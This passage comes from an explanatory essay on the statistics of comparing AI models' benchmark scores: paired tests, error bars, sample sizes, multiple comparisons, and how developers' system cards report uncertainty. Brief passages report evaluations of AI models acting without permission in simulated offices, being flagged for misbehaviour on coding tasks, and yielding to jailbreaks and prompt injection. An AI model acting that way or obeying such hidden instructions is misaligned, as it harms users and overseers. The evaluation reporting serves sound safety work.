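| **A fails** | 36 | 108 | 144 |
| **Total** | 232 | 168 | 400 |

A scores 64% and B scores 58%, with standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points. A reader can compare the two scores in several ways:

| Method | Result | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bars of one standard error | 61.6–66.4% and 55.5–60.5%, no overlap | "A is the clear winner" |
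| 95% confidence intervals | 59.3–68.7% and 53.2–62.8%, overlap | "There is no difference" |
| Unpaired test | Gap of 6 points (−0.7 to 12.7), p ≈ 0.08 | "There is no difference" |
| Paired comparison | Gap of 6 points (1.2 to 10.8), p ≈ 0.01 | "A is probably better, by an uncertain amount" |

The unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error of the gap is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which here is √(2.40² + 2.47²) = 3.44 points. The gap is 1.74 times this standard error, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

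The paired comparison scores each question +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these 400 scores is (60 − 36)/400 = 0.06, the same 6-point gap. Their variance is 96/400 − 0.06² = 0.2364, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.2364/400), or 2.43 points, and the 95% interval is 6 ± 4.8 points.

A simpler check, McNemar's test, uses only the 96 questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 36 would occur about 2% of the time.

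The paired comparison is the right one here because it uses all the information in the table. With a flat prior, it gives a 99% probability that A is better at questions of this kind. The size of the lead is still uncertain. If it is 1.2 points, a user who switched from B to A would gain one extra success in about 83 tasks. If it is 10.8 points, the user would gain one in about nine.

### Why pairing helps

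Some questions are hard for every model. If a benchmark happens to contain many of them, both scores fall together and the gap between them changes little. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of the gap that takes account of this:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. It is 0 if their successes are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. In the example r is 0.50, which halves the variance of the gap. Pairing therefore reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of questions would, without further trials.

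The same two scores and the same two error bars could also come from very different results:

| Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | r | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | 24 | 0 | 144 | 0.88 | 3.7 to 8.3 |
| 196 | 60 | 36 | 108 | 0.50 | 1.2 to 10.8 |
| 148 | 108 | 84 | 60 | 0.00 | −0.8 to 12.8 |
| 88 | 168 | 144 | 0 | −0.64 | −2.6 to 14.6 |

In the first row, A solves everything that B solves and 24 more questions. In the last row, each model solves questions that the other fails, perhaps because one is good at physics and the other at law. Miller expects positive correlations in practice, even between unrelated models. A reader who has only the two standard errors can still use the unpaired formula. When the correlation is positive, this formula overstates the uncertainty in the gap, so a gap that is significant by the formula will also be significant in a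 paired comparison.

Miller asks developers to publish the difference in score between each pair of models, its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores. The evaluator corrects for grouped questions and repeated trials as for a single score, but applies the corrections to the differences between the models' scores.

These calculations are for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, there is no question-sampling noise for pairing to cancel, only the two models' run-to-run noise. In the example, the standard error from that noise could be anything up to about 2.4 points, so a comparison can reach different verdicts for the two kinds of accuracy, as NIST warned.

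### Reading overlap

If two models' scores are independent and each has a standard error of s, the gap between them has a standard error of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. When their 95% intervals just touch, the scores are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. That is 3.92/√2 = 2.77 standard errors of the gap, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. When bars of one standard error just touch, the scores are only 2s apart. That is 1.41 standard errors of the gap, which gives a p-value of about 0.16.

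| Bars show | p if they just touch | Position of the bars when p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.16 | A space of 0.77 standard errors between them |
| 83% confidence interval | 0.05 | Just touching |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.006 | Overlapping by 29% of their length |

Whether two error bars touch is therefore too strict a test of significance for 95% intervals and too lenient for bars of one standard error. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, found that similar rules hold for percentages, whose intervals are often longer on one side than the other.

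In a paired comparison with r = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is s instead of 1.41s. Two models then differ significantly if each score lies outside the other's 95% interval, even when the intervals overlap by nearly half their length. A and B meet this condition, since A's 64% is above the top of B's interval (62.8%) and B's 58% is below the bottom of A's (59.3%).

Belia and colleagues tested whether researchers know these rules in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005). They invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars. The participants had to adjust the figure until the averages were just significantly different at the 5% level. From 473 responses, the study concluded that many leading researchers had "severe misconceptions" about how error bars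 relate to significance. Respondents did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals, which overlap in the correct answer, from standard error bars, which have a gap between them. They also failed to appreciate how much the comparison depends on whether the two averages are independent, which two models' scores on the same questions are not.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* uses a chart on which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar, one standard error each way, does not overlap the others. When Arawjo doubles the bars, they overlap. This shows that the first impression was too confident, but not that the models are equal. Arawjo acknowledges in a footnote that models whose 95% intervals overlap slightly can still differ significantly, but thinks some extra caution is arguably warranted because benchmarks are imperfect measures of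 the skill they are meant to test. That worry is reasonable, but a longer bar is a poor way to express it, because readers can't tell how much of the bar is for sampling noise and how much is for doubts about the benchmark.

If a system card lists one model at 64% ± 2.4 and another at 69% ± 2.4 without explaining the ±, a reader can't tell whether the evidence for a difference is weak or strong. An unpaired test gives p ≈ 0.14 if the ± is a standard error and p ≈ 0.004 if it is a 95% interval. If the ± is a standard error and the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test gives p ≈ 0.04.

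Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest. For a comparison of two models, that is a single bar for the difference between their scores. In the example, this bar would run from 1.2 to 10.8 points, and readers would not have to judge how much the two models' separate bars overlap.

### How many questions a comparison needs

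Miller adapts a standard formula to find how many questions an evaluator needs for a given power, the chance of detecting a real difference:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (D + R_A/K_A + R_B/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.
- D is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' pass rates.
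- R_A and R_B are the models' run-to-run variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per question.

With one pass/fail trial per question, the three variances add up to the share of questions on which the models disagree, minus δ². Suppose the models disagree on 24% of questions, as A and B do, and the evaluator wants to detect a 3-point gap:

n = 2.80² × (0.24 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 2,100

| Gap to detect | Questions, paired | Questions, unpaired |
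|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18,800 | 37,700 |
| 2 points | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| 6 points | 520 | 1,050 |
| 10 points | 180 | 380 |

The unpaired column assumes that both models score about 60%. Because δ is squared, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

Miller's example assumes no run-to-run noise, pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But under those assumptions D is 1/12, not 1/9 as Miller has it, so the correct number is about 730. A correlation of one third would give 969. The advice still holds, because with one pass/fail trial per question, a benchmark would need many more than 1,000 questions.

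Extra trials help when the number of questions is fixed. With 198 questions, the same spread of pass rates and one trial each, the smallest gap an evaluator could detect with 80% power is about 12.9 points. Ten trials per question reduce it to about 6.8. (Miller's figures, 13.2 and 7.5, contain the same slip.)

An evaluation with low power also distorts the differences it finds. Suppose A is truly 3 points better than B. With 400 questions, the paired comparison has only a 23% chance of detecting this. The observed gap has to be at least 4.8 points to be significant. If a developer announces only significant improvements, every gap it announces in A's favour will therefore be at least 60% too large.

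### Ten models and 45 comparisons

A 5% significance level allows one false alarm in 20 comparisons of equally good models. A chart of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good, an evaluator who tests every pair should expect 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false differences. False alarms tend to cluster, because a model that scores high by chance will appear to beat several others. Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%.

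Reports often print the highest score in bold, and Miller notes that they do not necessarily test whether it is significantly higher than the rest. Suppose ten equally good models each have a 64% chance of success on average, the benchmark has 400 questions and the correlation between models is 0.5. By chance alone, the score in bold will typically be about 5 points above the worst and 1 point above the second best.

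Bold type also encourages readers to count wins. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show the problem:

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 points | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to 1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 points | −6.1 to 0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would therefore reverse the first impression and lean towards Galleon being better overall. This goes too far, because the intervals for HumanEval and MGSM lie mostly on Dreadnought's side and the three benchmarks test different skills. The results support the claim that Galleon is better at MATH but leave the other two comparisons unsettled.

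The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. With 45 pairs the threshold becomes 0.0011, so the gap between A and B, with p ≈ 0.01, would no longer be significant. Holm's method, which is less severe, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both corrections lower power. At a threshold of 0.0011, an evaluator would need about 4,500 questions to detect a 3-point gap, instead of 2,100.

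Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons the evaluator planned. A company checking whether one particular model beats the one it already uses is making a single comparison, while a reader who picks out the largest gap on a chart has in effect made all 45. Gigerenzer illustrates the difference with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. A psychologist's rats had not behaved in a maze as he predicted, but they seemed to alternate between left and right, and he asked Feynman to calculate how likely this was by chance. Feynman replied that the calculation made no sense, because the psychologist had chosen the pattern after seeing it, and that he needed a new experiment. The psychologist ran one, and the rats did not alternate.

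Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper about software for comparing evaluation results, applies Holm's method to real scores. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models lists nine models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

| Pair | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |
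| Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 0.8 points |

The usual unpaired formula gives each of these gaps a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would be significant if tested alone. But Chandrahas had only the published totals, not the results for each question, and so could not run a paired test. Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired test could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. A correlation of about 0.1 would be enough to make all three significant, even after Holm's correction. Leaving out the correction makes the ranking look more certain than it is, but the lack of question-level results probably matters more here, and it makes the ranking look less certain.

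### Differences too small to matter

With enough questions, almost any two models will differ significantly. The psychologist Paul Meehl made a general prediction of this kind in 1978, which Gigerenzer calls Meehl's conjecture. According to this conjecture, a researcher who guesses at random which of two groups will score higher in a large study without random assignment has about a 50% chance of getting a significant result in the guessed direction. With a large enough sample, even a small difference will be significant, and a random guess about its direction is right half of the time. Waller tested the conjecture in his experiment with random guesses about men's and women's questionnaire answers. Many of the differences he found were 50 to 100 times their standard errors.

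Two AI models with different training are even less likely than men and women to have exactly the same average, so the hypothesis that they are equal is almost certainly false before anyone runs a test. A significant result therefore mainly shows that the benchmark was large enough to detect the difference. If two models disagree on 24% of questions, a gap of half a percentage point becomes significant at about 37,000 questions. With that gap, a user with 200 tasks could expect one more success from the better model.

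For this reason the interval for the gap is more useful than the p-value. An evaluator can also test a hypothesis that matters to the decision. Suppose switching from B to A is worth the cost only if A is at least 3 points better. The observed gap of 6 is 1.2 standard errors above 3, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. With a flat prior, there is an 89% chance that the lead is more than 3 points. The company can weigh that figure against the cost of switching, which it could not do if it knew only that the gap was "significant at the 5% level".

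### Differences in test set-up

All the calculations so far assume that the evaluator tested both models in the same way. Developers often take rivals' scores from other reports, where the model may have had different tools, instructions or time limits. No statistical test on the scores can correct for these differences. Chandrahas points out that Meta does not disclose in its table whether it tested every competing model itself or copied some scores from their developers.

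The effect of a model's set-up can be as large as the gap itself. Anthropic's own score for Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 differs from the leaderboard's by 2.5 points. That difference may be mostly noise, but suppose B's set-up had lowered its score by that much. A's lead would then be 3.5 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 8.3, and no longer significant. If the set-up had instead raised B's score by 2.5 points, A's true lead would be 8.5. Adding questions shrinks the error bar but doesn't reduce the bias.

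The research organisation Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for every model, and takes other results from official leaderboards or primary sources. It warns that developers may choose which scores to report to make their models look better. Epoch and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias by publishing their own results whatever the outcome.

### Epoch AI's Bayesian index

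Epoch AI combines these results in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single number for general capability. In 2026 it moved the index to a Bayesian model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it works. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

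1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model for which C equals D should score 50%. The slope makes a large difference to what a gap in scores means. As a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on one benchmark, WeirdML, and from 48% to 72% on another, ARC-AGI.

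Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The fitting procedure produces thousands of plausible sets of values, each with a capability for every model. The share of sets in which one model has a higher capability than another estimates the probability that the first model is more capable. Epoch AI reports each model's average capability and a 90% credible interval.

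The intervals on the chart still cannot replace that comparison. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no error bar, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. If the estimated distance between the two fixed models is 5% too large, a model at 174 should be at 176.2, and one at 172 should be at 174.1. Both move by about 2 points, but the gap between them changes by only 0.1. Two strong models can therefore have wide, overlapping intervals while their order is nearly certain, for the same reason that pairing helps on a single benchmark.

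Readers often can't tell from separate intervals alone whether two models differ. In an Epoch AI table of leading reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The overlap does not show how likely o3 is to be the more capable model. The size of the 2.5-point gap is easier to interpret, because 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

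The method also captures some noise that error bars based on the number of questions leave out. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's noise from how far actual scores fall from the fitted curve. If set-ups vary haphazardly between reports, the scores scatter more and the intervals widen. The method would still not detect a bias that consistently favours one developer, or training aimed at particular benchmarks.

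The results also depend on the statistical model's assumptions. The distribution Epoch AI uses cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so it replaces such scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index changes with the replacement value. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula places a model that scores 99.9% about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 99.99% about 44 points above it. The other scores in the fit reduce this effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. But a credible interval computed with one replacement value does not include the uncertainty about which value to use.

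## What current evaluation reports state

The comparisons above require evaluators to publish details such as the number of questions and trials and the meaning of the error bars. The best count of how often statistical information is missing comes from research papers. For AI companies and independent evaluators, there are only individual examples, and reporting sometimes varies within one document.

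### A survey of 445 benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened these and left 522. A team of 29 experts checked those and kept 445. For each paper, an expert recorded how it defined the skill it set out to measure, chose its questions, scored the answers and supported its claims.

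For 46 of the papers, a second expert repeated the review. Agreement between the two reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer 76% of the time. But the average covers 30 questions, many of which require more judgment than checking whether a paper has error bars.

The 16% includes any paper with an uncertainty estimate, even an unlabelled one, so the share that gave readers everything they needed was probably lower. It also covers academic papers up to 2024, many of which aimed more to introduce a benchmark than to rank models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, repeats the figure and cautions that it does not mean every reported difference is noise. A large gap on a large benchmark can be real even if nobody tested it.

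Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling to choose questions for any part of their benchmark, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. For most of these benchmarks, the usual error bar for generalized accuracy would therefore be an approximation even if it were labeled perfectly. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from an exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers, and the error bar would not reflect this.

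### Examples from six organisations

The table below shows what several organisations state about particular results. It includes OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for its Gemini 3 Deep Think model, and results that Anthropic quotes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. These examples are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

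| Report and result | Questions | Trials per question | Interval | Method stated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summary of capabilities | Not in the table | 5 unless noted | None | None | Best score in bold |
| Anthropic, ArXivMath | 49 | 4 | None mentioned | None | Mythos 5.1 against rivals |
| Anthropic, Chartography | 100 | 5 | 95% | None | Fable 5.1 against earlier models |
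| Anthropic, teams of agents | 166 | Not stated | 95% | Variance across tasks | Teams against single agents |
| OpenAI, known jailbreaks | Not in the text | Not in the text | 95% | None in the text | Astra against earlier models |
| OpenAI, HealthBench | Not stated | Not stated | None | None | Astra against earlier models |
| OpenAI, prompt injection | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | None mentioned | None | Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol |
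| Google DeepMind, chemistry olympiad | 9 | 8 | None mentioned | None | "Gold-medal level" |
| METR, time horizons | About 230 | Usually 8 | 95% | Hierarchical bootstrap | Models placed on a trend |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Many benchmarks | Varies | 90% credible | Bayesian model | Models ranked |
| Artificial Analysis, GDPval-AA v2 | 220 | Not quoted | Mentioned, width not quoted | Ratings from pairwise judgments | Models ranked |

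Some of these documents already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for the 5.1 models in November, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a Gemini 4 Argon card updated in October.

Even a stated number of trials can be ambiguous. Google DeepMind averaged its chemistry results over eight runs, but for a physics benchmark it reports "pass@8", which counts a question as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question on each attempt would score about 30% with averaging and about 94% with pass@8. Averaging eight runs also does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions when a benchmark has only nine.

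### One system card, several standards

The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 opens with a summary table that has 14 rows of results and four columns of models. The best score in each row is in bold, and Fable 5.1 or its twin Mythos 5.1 has the best score in nine rows. The table has no error bars, and its caption gives the number of trials but not the number of questions.

The card later gives the number of questions for many of these benchmarks, so readers can check whether the bold type marks a reliable lead. The calculation below uses the unpaired formula and assumes that each model either always passes a question or always fails it. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because repeated trials and pairing would reduce it. The last column gives the correlation between the two models' results that would make the lead significant at the 5% level.

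| Benchmark | Best score | Second best | Questions | Unpaired p-value | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5.1, 52.6% | Opus 5, 29.0% | 70 | 0.003 | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Fable 5.1, 60.9% | Fable 5, 57.8% | 2,500 | 0.03 | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Fable 5.1, 65.0% | Fable 5, 63.8% | 2,500 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | Fable 5.1, 41.7% | Opus 5, 39.6% | 108 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
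| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 5, 89.5% | Fable 5.1, 89.1% | 300 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The first two leads are significant even by this strict test, and the third might be significant in a paired comparison. The last two are much weaker. The summary table bolds Opus 5's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, where it leads by 0.4 points, or about one problem in 300, just as it bolds Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the lead is 23.6 points.

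Several charts later in the chapter do have error bars. One shows results on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks on reading specialised charts such as wind roses and Sankey diagrams. Without tools, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% and Fable 5 scored 36.6%, averaged over five runs and "Shown with 95% CI". If Anthropic treated all 500 answers as independent, the interval for Fable 5.1 is about ±4.3 points. If it treated the 100 tasks as the sample, the interval could be as wide as ±9.7 points. An unpaired comparison of the two models gives p ≈ 0.05 in the first case and up to 0.38 in the second. A reader could guess which method Anthropic used by measuring the bar on the chart, but it would be easier if the caption stated the method.

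Anthropic's description of BenchCAD, a test of writing code for mechanical parts, is more useful because it shows how much the choice of files matters. Anthropic drew a random 1,000 of the benchmark's 17,900 files and reports that scores on this subset have historically been within 0.01 of scores on the full set. With tools, Fable 5.1 scored 0.843 and Opus 5 scored 0.821. Even if the subset raised Fable 5.1's score by 0.01 and lowered Opus 5's by 0.01, Fable 5.1 would still be slightly ahead on the full set.

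The card reports a much larger sample for a less prominent result, the emotional tone of Anthropic's models. Anthropic analysed about 20,000 conversations per model on each of two products and shows the results with 95% confidence intervals. On claude.ai, 74.5% of Mythos 5.1's conversations were neutral in tone, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5. If the conversations are independent, each interval is about ±0.6 percentage points and the gap between the models is almost six standard errors.

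Anthropic nevertheless describes Mythos 5.1's results as similar to those of its other leading models. This is reasonable, because a reliable difference can still be small. The samples also differed, since Mythos 5.1's conversations came from tests before its release and the others came from ordinary use.

The result on 1,235 legal tasks, 19.09% (± 0.92, n=5), shows why a bare ± can be impossible to decode even when the number of tasks is known. At least three meanings fit the data:

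| Possible meaning of ± 0.92 | 95% interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard error, with tasks as the sample | ±1.8 points |
| Standard deviation across the five runs | ±1.5 points |
| 95% interval for run-to-run noise | ±1.2 points |

Here the ambiguity does little harm, because 1,235 tasks are enough to make the interval fairly narrow under any of the three.

Error bar labels differ even between charts from the same automated behavioral audit. The caption in the welfare chapter has "95% bootstrap CI", while the one in the alignment chapter has only "95% CI". Anthropic evidently knows how it calculated these intervals, so the shorter label looks like an editorial inconsistency that a house style for captions would fix.

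### Nine runs in 196

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on the June 2026 set of ArXivMath, averaged over four runs on 49 problems, but gives no error bar. It compares this score with 86.73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, taken from the public leaderboard of MathArena, which maintains the benchmark.

Mythos 5.1 attempted 49 problems four times each and succeeded in 179 of the 196 attempts. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had four runs, it succeeded in 170, so the gap of 4.6 points is a difference of nine successful attempts.

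Anthropic does not state how many runs the leaderboard used for the other models, but the percentages suggest that the number differed between models on the same chart. GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.73% fits 170 successes in 196 attempts, which would mean four runs of 49 problems, or 85 in 98, which would mean two. The 65.99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does not match any whole number of successes in 196, but it does match 97 in 147, or three runs.

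If GPT-5.6 Sol had four runs, an unpaired test that treats all 196 attempts as independent gives p ≈ 0.14. If each model always solved or always failed a given problem, the sample would effectively be 49 and p would be about 0.47. A paired comparison could give a clearer answer, but it depends on where the nine attempts fall:

- Suppose the models differ on nine problems, and on each of them Mythos 5.1 succeeds once more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead is then spread over many problems, and p ≈ 0.002.
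- Suppose Mythos 5.1 always solves two problems that GPT-5.6 Sol always fails, and succeeds once more on a third. The lead then depends almost entirely on two problems, and p ≈ 0.12.

If GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on some problems, the evidence would be weaker. Only results for each problem could settle the matter.

Anthropic notes that Mythos 5.1's training data may overlap with June 2026, and it has not checked whether the data included some of the papers behind the problems. If the model had memorised the answers to two problems that it could not otherwise solve, that would account for eight of the nine attempts. An error bar would not have shown this possibility.

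### A table from which readers can compute the error bars

For Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks, the card has a table with no error bars but enough detail to calculate them. Each model had three trials per task, and Anthropic reports three percentages: the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved all three times. Fable 5.1's figures are 77.8%, 81.5% and 73.1%, and Opus 5's are 80.6%, 87.0% and 73.1%. With 108 tasks, only one set of counts fits each model:

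| Successes in three trials | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79 tasks | 79 tasks |
| 2 | 6 tasks | 9 tasks |
| 1 | 3 tasks | 6 tasks |
| 0 | 20 tasks | 14 tasks |

For benchmark accuracy, only the tasks with mixed results contribute to the estimated standard error, which is 0.9 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.2 for Opus 5. For generalized accuracy, the standard errors are 3.8 and 3.4 points.

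Opus 5 leads by 2.8 points. The standard error of this lead is about 1.5 points for benchmark accuracy (p ≈ 0.07) and 5.1 points for generalized accuracy without pairing. A paired comparison would reduce the second standard error, but not below 1.5 points, because pairing does not remove run-to-run noise. The lead is not significant on either measure.

The set-ups also differed. Fable 5.1 ran with its safety classifiers on, while the other models ran without classifiers. The classifiers ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, which Anthropic counted as failures. If Fable 5.1 would have succeeded in all four without the classifiers, they account for 1.2 of the 2.8 points.

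### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's reporting also varies within its card. A table of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, includes 95% confidence intervals in brackets. OpenAI calls the prompts "a fixed set" but does not say how many there are. For an evaluation with harmful images and text, OpenAI writes that Astra's decline in the "hate" category "is not statistically significant", but the sentence does not give the statistical test, the p-value or the number of prompts.

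OpenAI reports scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, to a tenth of a point without error bars. On the professional version, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Anthropic reports results on the same benchmark with 95% confidence intervals and states the number of conversations, 525, in its card. With 525 conversations, a 4.2-point lead is significant in a paired comparison if the differences between the two models' scores on each conversation have a standard deviation below about 49 points. Scores with partial credit usually vary less than that, so Astra's lead is probably not due to the choice of conversations.

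OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Error bars around the original scores would have been centred on the wrong values. OpenAI recorded the correction in a dated change log, another kind of disclosure that readers need.

Leaving out the sample size matters much more for some of OpenAI's comparisons than for others. In one evaluation, models worked in simulated offices where they could cause harm by accident, for example by sending money without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Even with 100 cases for each model, an unpaired test would give p < 0.001.

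OpenAI also tested Astra with a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval, and reports that this "reduced this rate further", from 3.4% to 3.0%. In an unpaired comparison, a difference that small would be significant only with about 15,000 cases in each condition. In one category, data leaks, the rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. The claim may be right, but the table gives no sample size to support it.

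In another test, OpenAI simulated Astra's use by its own staff on more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview of the card gives the number of tasks but not the number of flags, which determines the uncertainty when flags are rare. If the flags are independent, two possible counts give very different intervals:

| Flags for GPT-5.6 Sol | Flags for Astra | 95% interval for the change |
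|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 81% fewer to 14% more |
| 1,000 | 470 | 58% fewer to 48% fewer |

A sample of 54,000 sounds decisive, but in the first case it would leave open whether Astra was any better.

The prompt injection result is more reliable. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that an attack would succeed at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the attacks probably resemble each other, but the gap would still be statistically significant if they provided only as much information as a few dozen independent attacks.

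According to the caption, the shading in the chart for this result shows the chance of a successful attack within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Readers might mistake it for uncertainty. In Anthropic's charts of agent teams, shading does show a 95% confidence interval.

### Who labels error bars

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo describes how several organisations label their error bars. Almost all of the examples showed one standard error. They come from charts Arawjo had recently seen, not from a systematic search.

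Arawjo's mildest complaint is about Google DeepMind, which reported the accuracy of a mathematics system as a score ± its standard error, so readers knew what the ± meant. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, gave scores with an unexplained ±, and its full leaderboard called this only a "range". Epoch AI's interactive chart identified its bars as standard errors in only two views of the data. Epoch AI's newer capabilities index, a separate product, specifies 90% credible intervals.

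Anthropic has partly answered Arawjo's questions about its "within problems" label. In the Fable 5.1 card, the chart captions for Chartography, BenchCAD, HealthBench and GDP.pdf (a test of reading long documents) all specify 95% confidence intervals, but most do not explain how Anthropic calculated them. This card and Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview both contain counterexamples to Arawjo's impression that developers rarely plot 95% intervals.

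A report can also refer to an interval without giving it. In GDPval-AA v2, a judge chooses between pairs of work products from different models, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Fable 5.1 is rated 1853 at its maximum effort setting and 1835 at the next setting down. Anthropic says the lower setting "matches max within the confidence interval", but describes Fable 5.1 as "ahead of" Opus 5, which is rated 1824. Anthropic is treating an 18-point gap as a match and a 29-point gap as a lead without giving the width of the interval. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated side would win 53% of comparisons with an 18-point gap and 54% with a 29-point gap.

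METR was the only organisation Arawjo found using labelled 95% intervals, and it explains them well. Its January note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The writer explains that the interval comes from a bootstrap and says "I really have no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

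Readers can still miss the uncertainty that a report states. Arawjo found the error bars on METR's chart almost too faint to see. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that readers had to hover over Claude Opus 4.6's point to see how wide its interval was. It suggested that the model's impressive score had helped make progress appear to be accelerating. METR's David Rein had warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

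METR does not put an interval on every comparison. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) judges the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It bases this mainly on one task, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. METR could not estimate how much the result depends on the choice of task by repeating a single task. It presents the conclusion as its belief and explains the basis for it, which is more useful than an error bar computed from repeated attempts.

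## Safety results reported as "none found" or "within error bars"

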